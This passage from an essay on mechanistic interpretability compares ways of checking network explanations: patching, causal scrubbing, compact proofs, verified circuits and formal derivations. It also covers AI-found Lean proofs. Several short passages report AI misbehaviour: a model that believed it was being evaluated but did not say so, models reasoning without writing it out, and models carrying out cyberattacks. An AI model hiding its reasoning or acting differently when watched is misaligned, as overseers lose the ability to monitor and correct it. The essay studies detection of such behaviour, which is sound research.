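Equality saturation avoids the choice by keeping every version. It stores expressions in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions already proved equal. Applying a rule adds a new expression to a group or merges two groups, and never deletes anything. In the example, all four lines end up in one group, whatever order the program applies the rules in. If the program records the reason for each merge, it can also output the derivation.

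A sum of ten different variables has about 17.6 billion versions, counting every order and every placement of brackets. An e-graph needs only about 57,000 entries to store them all, because its groups share their parts. The number of entries still roughly triples with each additional variable, so a unit with 100 inputs needs another approach, such as a single box that adds any number of inputs in any order.

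Sharing can also merge random boxes that should stay separate. If "coin ½" is an ordinary expression, the e-graph stores it once and treats two separate tosses as one. To prevent this, the program has to give each toss its own name or work on diagrams with explicit copying.

The machine-learning methods described earlier rewrite ZX-diagrams to make a circuit smaller. To prove an explanation correct, a program is instead given both diagrams and has to find a sequence of rewrites that turns one into the other.

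### AI-written proofs

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find a proof of length n. He wrote that if it took only about n or n² steps, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. No general method this fast is known, but AI systems have recently become very good at finding proofs in practice.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics, some with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Lean code runs to 17.4 million lines.

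That month Anthropic and OpenAI also published separate AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, less than four hours apart. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 新智元, gives their lengths as about 73,000 lines of Lean for Anthropic's proof and 440,000 for OpenAI's. The two prove slightly different bounds, but the difference in length suggests that the first proof found is a poor guide to the length of the shortest.

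A person still has to check that the statement in Lean is the intended one. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this a greater concern than bugs in Lean. Szeider examined the Lean statement for OpenAI's refutation of ETH and found it correct, although its bound is weaker than the one in the paper.

More efficient search makes it more likely that someone finds a derivation of manageable length, if one exists. It can't shorten the shortest derivation, which depends only on the equation and the rules. Lemmas can make a proof far more compact than a plain list of rewrite steps. If the first lemma takes one step and each later lemma uses the previous one twice, the thirtieth stands for more than 500 million steps, though all thirty fit on a page. But a machine can also check proofs with lemmas quickly, so Cook and Reckhow's argument applies to them too.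 Unless NP = coNP, some true equations have no short proof for an AI system to find, even with lemmas.

A failed search is therefore hard to interpret. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt to settle P versus NP with AI agents. After about twenty hours, it had produced 457 lemmas checked in Lean but no answer. Someone who fails to derive an explanation of a network is similarly unsure whether the equation is false or its derivation is too long to find. It makes sense to search for a counterexample at the same time. For a deterministic network, a counterexample consists of one input and one setting of the opened units, and checking it takes a single run of each model.

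## What a derivation would add to existing checks of explanations

Researchers already change a network's internal values to look for counterexamples to explanations, but only on a sample of inputs. Since 2024, a few groups have proved statements about all inputs or whole regions of them, but these statements are mainly about the network's outputs.

### Swapping activations on sampled inputs

In activation patching, a researcher copies some units' values from one run of the network into another and measures how much the output changes. Patching helps locate where a network stores a piece of information, and it requires no theory of what the units compute.

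In an interchange intervention, the researcher makes matching swaps in the model and the explanation. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of sampled swaps on which the two outputs agree. The map τ is often trained also. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) describes the standard method, distributed alignment search, which fixes the number of dimensions for each variable and then trains a change of variables to make the outputs agree as often as possible.

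Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes many changes at once that should make no difference if the explanation is right, then measures how much of the network's performance survives. In the toy network, the correct explanation implies that h matters only through a AND b. On the input (1, 0, 0), one may therefore replace h with its value on any other input where a AND b is false, and the output stays at 0. If h instead stood for the rival explanation's variable P = a OR c, one could also copy h from (1, 1, 0), where P is also true. But that changes the output to 1, so scrubbing, too, rejects the pairing of h with P.

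All these scores are averages over sampled inputs. Averages can also hide errors that cancel. If scrubbing makes the network wrong on 50 inputs and accidentally right on 50 others, its accuracy doesn't change.

### Proofs that an explanation makes shorter

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove that small transformers are accurate. The models take four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head and no ReLU layers. The 151 models, trained from different random starting points, averaged 99.92% accuracy.

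Analysis of one model suggested that its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates. Measurements on the other models were consistent with this mechanism.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for every model with this architecture, the number is at most the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Their 102 versions range from one that runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs to ones that rely heavily on the explanation.

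| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its attention, copying and direct paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It works because an attention head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. For the input (5, 12, 40, 9), the proof only has to check inputs with 40 as the maximum, 9 at the end, and at most one other number, such as (5, 5, 40, 9) and (12, 12, 40, 9). If the model gets all of these right, it also gets the original right. The number of cases then scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴.

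Shorter proofs have to bound parts of the model separately, which can make the overall bound looser than necessary. Suppose two parts add −10y and 10y + z to the score of the correct answer, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. The total is z, so its minimum is −1. Bounding the parts separately gives −10 − 1 = −11, because the first part is lowest when y = 1 and the second when y = 0. Moving 10y, the second part's average over z, into the first part fixes this. The lower bounds are then 0 and −1, which add up to the true minimum. This step doubled the accuracy that the full-explanation proof could establish.

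A proof has to allow for the worst possible value of anything the explanation leaves out, which makes it a stricter test than an ordinary experiment. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, measured accuracy stayed at about 99.9%, but a proof can't rely on that measurement.

This pessimism caused their main difficulty. The matrix that determines where a model attends is a product of smaller matrices, and one pattern in it is about 620 times as strong as the next. Keeping only that pattern introduces a small error. But simplifying each smaller matrix separately, and assuming that the leftover noise combines in the worst way, gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing. Errors that carry over from layer to layer cause the same problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that there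 is often no short explanation for why such noise doesn't build up, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical noise.

The theorem is about outputs, and the strongest bound came from the proof that used no explanation. The evidence about the mechanism is indirect and rests on the expectation that a faithful explanation makes a proof short and its bound tight. At a fixed proof length, the bounds were tighter for models that the explanation fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, whatever its source. Compact proofs also cover softmax attention, which the complete calculi for ReLU networks do not, but so far only in one-layer models.

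### Circuits with guarantees

In interpretability, a circuit is a subset of a network's components that is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers usually find circuits with heuristics and test them on samples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers, programs that can prove a property of a network for a whole region of inputs, to find circuits with three guarantees:

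- The circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs.
- The agreement survives when the values patched into the rest of the network vary over a continuous range.
- The circuit is minimal.

A circuit can be minimal in several senses. Suppose unit A can produce a behaviour alone, and B and C can produce it together. The circuit {B, C} is minimal in the sense that removing either unit loses the behaviour, but {A} is smaller. In experiments on vision models, the method's circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than those from standard methods.

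Finding the smallest circuit is hard in the worst case. A circuit with no components reproduces a ReLU network that outputs ReLU(f) if and only if f is never positive. A method that always finds the smallest circuit would therefore also determine whether f is ever positive, which is NP-hard. The search may still succeed on particular networks or small regions, where verifiers already work.

A circuit also says only which components matter. Somebody still has to explain what they compute.

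| Check | Inputs covered | What it tests | Strength of the claim | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Sampled | Effect of internal values on outputs | A measurement | The sample and the choice of patched values |
| Interchange interventions | Sampled pairs | Internal variables, through their effect on outputs | Average agreement | The sample and τ |
| Causal scrubbing | Sampled | The same, by changes that shouldn't matter | Average performance kept | The sample and the score |
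| Compact proofs | All | Outputs | A lower bound on accuracy | The mathematical argument and the program |
| Provable circuits | All in a region | Agreement between circuit and network, including under patching | Guaranteed in the region | The verifier |
| Derivation | All that the equation covers | Internal variables whose wires are open | Exact, or within a proved bound | The checker, the translation into diagrams and τ |

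### What changes with a derivation

A derivation of the consistency equation would have the coverage of the proof-based methods, applying to every input and every allowed setting of the opened units. Like interchange interventions, it would also address what each unit stands for, because the equation includes this.

A derivation would also reduce how much outsiders have to trust its author. Suppose a company publishes an explanation of its model as evidence that the model is safe. If the explanation is supported by a test score, outsiders have to trust the company's choice of inputs or run their own tests. They could instead run a derivation through a checker, even if a model they distrust produced it. They would still have to confirm that the diagram matches the deployed network, including how the network rounds numbers, and that the equation expresses the company's claim.

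People could also reuse proved parts. Englberger and Dhami point out that an abstraction of an abstraction is again an abstraction. One team could therefore prove that a network implements a detailed model, and another could prove, without looking at the network, that the detailed model implements a simpler one.

Reusing a proof after retraining is harder, because retraining usually changes every weight slightly and a proof about the exact old weights no longer applies. A more general lemma could still apply. For example, if τ rounds values below ½ to 0 and all others to 1, then ReLU(a + b − t) represents a AND b for every t above 0.5 and up to 1.5. One proof covers every retrained version of this unit in which t stays in that range and both input weights stay at 1. The proof for the rest of the network can use this lemma without repeating its proof.

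### Whether the rules have to be complete

None of these benefits requires completeness. A finished derivation is valid as long as its rules are sound, and PyZX became useful with rules that are complete only for Clifford circuits. Gross and colleagues had no fixed list of rules and proved new lemmas as they needed them.

Completeness guarantees, as it did for users of the ZX-calculus, that a failed search for a derivation is never due to a missing rule. One missing rule can leave a whole class of true explanations without derivations. Whenever someone adds a rule to finish a stuck proof, somebody also has to check that the new rule is sound, and one of the published rules for Bayes nets was unsound.

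This advantage is limited in practice because a derivation may exist but be too long to find. There is also a general-purpose alternative. Alfred Tarski proved that the standard axioms for real arithmetic settle every statement built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers with the usual logical connectives and quantifiers. For a given ReLU network with rational weights, a piecewise-linear explanation and a piecewise-linear τ, the consistency equation is such a statement if the arithmetic is exact, so a proof assistant such as Lean can in principle prove it whenever it is true. A diagrammatic calculus that is complete for the same networks would have to offer something else, such as shorter proofs or steps that people can follow on a diagram of the network.

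Sound rules alone would therefore probably give most of the practical benefit. Completeness is most worth proving for a small, widely used fragment, because a missing rule there would hold up many people and the proof has to be done only once.

### When τ does the computing

Even a perfect derivation proves only that the equation holds for a particular τ. Sutter and colleagues prove that if τ may be any function after an invertible change of variables in each layer, this can be true of nearly any explanation. Their theorem states that every algorithm for a task passes all interchange tests on every network that solves the task, under these conditions:

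- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The toy network fails the second condition, which is why no τ could make the rival explanation with P = a OR c and Q = b OR c work. But suppose the hidden layer also had two idle units that copied a and b and had no effect on the output. The activations would then identify the input, and a sufficiently complicated map could calculate P and Q from a, b and c. When someone swaps in a new value of P or Q, the map could translate it back by setting h and c to values that make the output P AND Q. The idle units can hold any real number, so they can record the rest of the information and keep the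 map invertible. The rival would pass every interchange test even though the network never uses a OR c, because the map would do the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

The experiments show that training can find such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to a café. Ben gave a coffee to", where the answer is "Anna". The candidate explanation has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four sizes of Pythia language model, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest ever learned the task. With a non-linear map, the explanation reached perfect interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. These models have random weights, so they had no learned mechanism for the explanation to describe.

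In another experiment, a small network had to classify two pairs of vectors as alike if both pairs matched or neither did, and as different otherwise. With linear maps, explanations in terms of the separate comparisons fitted the early layers better than the last layer, which seemed to show where the network made the comparisons. With non-linear maps, these explanations fitted all layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated a location. Even on an untrained network, the best non-linear map reached more than 80%.

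One reply is that these maps overfit. Sutter and colleagues call the construction in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of the network and every input. When they trained a map for the name task on one set of names and tested it on others, interchange accuracy was low. Their other maps generalised to new test data, so testing on new data doesn't catch every bad map.

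Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the name task, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only once the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's performance. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a non-linearly stored causal variable in a pretrained large language model. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store causal variables non-linearly, in what are called "onion" representations. Some neuroscientists, who face the same choice when comparing brains with computational models, have argued that even arbitrary linear maps are too permissive. Linear maps in the name task also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

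Researchers had a similar debate about probes, small models trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. A large enough probe can memorise the answers, so some proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, and others proposed penalising its description length. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

A derivation would rule out a map τ that works only on the training names, because such a map makes the equation false and a false equation has no derivation. It would not rule out a map that works on every input by doing the computing itself. Requiring τ to be piecewise linear wouldn't be enough to exclude such maps, since piecewise-linear functions can reproduce any finite table of values. Anyone judging a derivation would therefore have to examine τ separately. Writing τ as a diagram shows its size, which could be counted as part of the explanation, much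 as Gauderis and colleagues count the description that relates a network's functions to human concepts. How large a τ is acceptable would still be a matter of judgement.

### Several explanations of one network

A network can have more than one correct explanation, even with a simple τ. For the toy network, the one-step explanation "Y = (a AND b) OR c" is as correct as the version with Z, just less detailed, so derivations of both would not conflict.

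Circuits are a more difficult case. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. Suppose the toy network had two identical units, h₁ and h₂, that each compute a AND b, and its output used the larger of their values. Deleting either unit would leave the behaviour intact, so {h₁} and {h₂} would both pass as circuits.

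An equation with open wires can settle this case. If Z is stored in h₁, setting h₁ to 0 should make Z false. But on the input (1, 1, 0), h₂ is still 1, and so is the output. The equation is therefore false for h₁ alone, and by the same argument for h₂ alone. It holds if Z corresponds to both units and we set them together.

A proof of one explanation doesn't refute another that uses a different τ. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can align with the same network. A claim such as "the model has no step that checks whether anyone is watching" is therefore much harder to establish than an explanation without such a step, because it would require ruling out every acceptable τ under which the network has such a step.

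### What a variable's name means

The rules don't depend on variable names. If someone proves an explanation in which a variable called "deception" controls whether a model hides information, the proof would still be valid if the variable were renamed "V17". The proof shows how the variable depends on the input and affects the output, but not whether "deception" is an accurate name for it.

For some names, whether the name fits the variable can be stated as a mathematical question. "An opening bracket has no matching closing bracket" has an exact definition for any text, so one could try to prove that a variable is 1 on exactly the texts where this is true. Deception has no such definition, and a variable that people call "deception" might be 1 whenever a text mentions lying, including in novels and police reports. Sorting examples by hand would help to distinguish deception from mentions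 of lying, but it would again check only a sample of texts.

The consistency and faithfulness conditions of Gauderis and colleagues tie each label to the function a component computes, but neither ensures that a reader understands the label as intended. If everyone agreed to use "deception" as shorthand for one particular function, both conditions would hold even if that function had nothing to do with deceiving anyone.

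A method that explains activations in sentences has a similar weakness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. They report that the descriptions become more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and other methods supported these findings. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, so the two trained models could in principle use a word to mean something other than its ordinary meaning.

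### Where the laboratories are putting their effort

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had moved away from fully explaining how models work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new work that describes models at other levels of detail (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that the team has to investigate actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real people and systems.

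Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress directly.

A derivation needs an explanation precise enough to write as an equation, and two of the teams best placed to produce such explanations have prioritized other work. Their decisions are evidence about what is useful soon and don't show that complete explanations are impossible, but they are a reason to doubt that we will have derivations for whole frontier models in the near future. A method that is right most of the time is also useful, for example to an investigator who has to find out this week why a model attacked a server.

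Some researchers still think the ambitious goal is within reach. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is finding simpler circuits that are also rigorously faithful, and points to work on networks with sparse circuits. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If the hypothesis holds up, τ would be easier to choose, because each variable could correspond to a few named neurons, reducing the need for a trained map that might do the computing itself. Someone would still have to turn "this neuron responds to dogs" into a statement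 that a proof can use.
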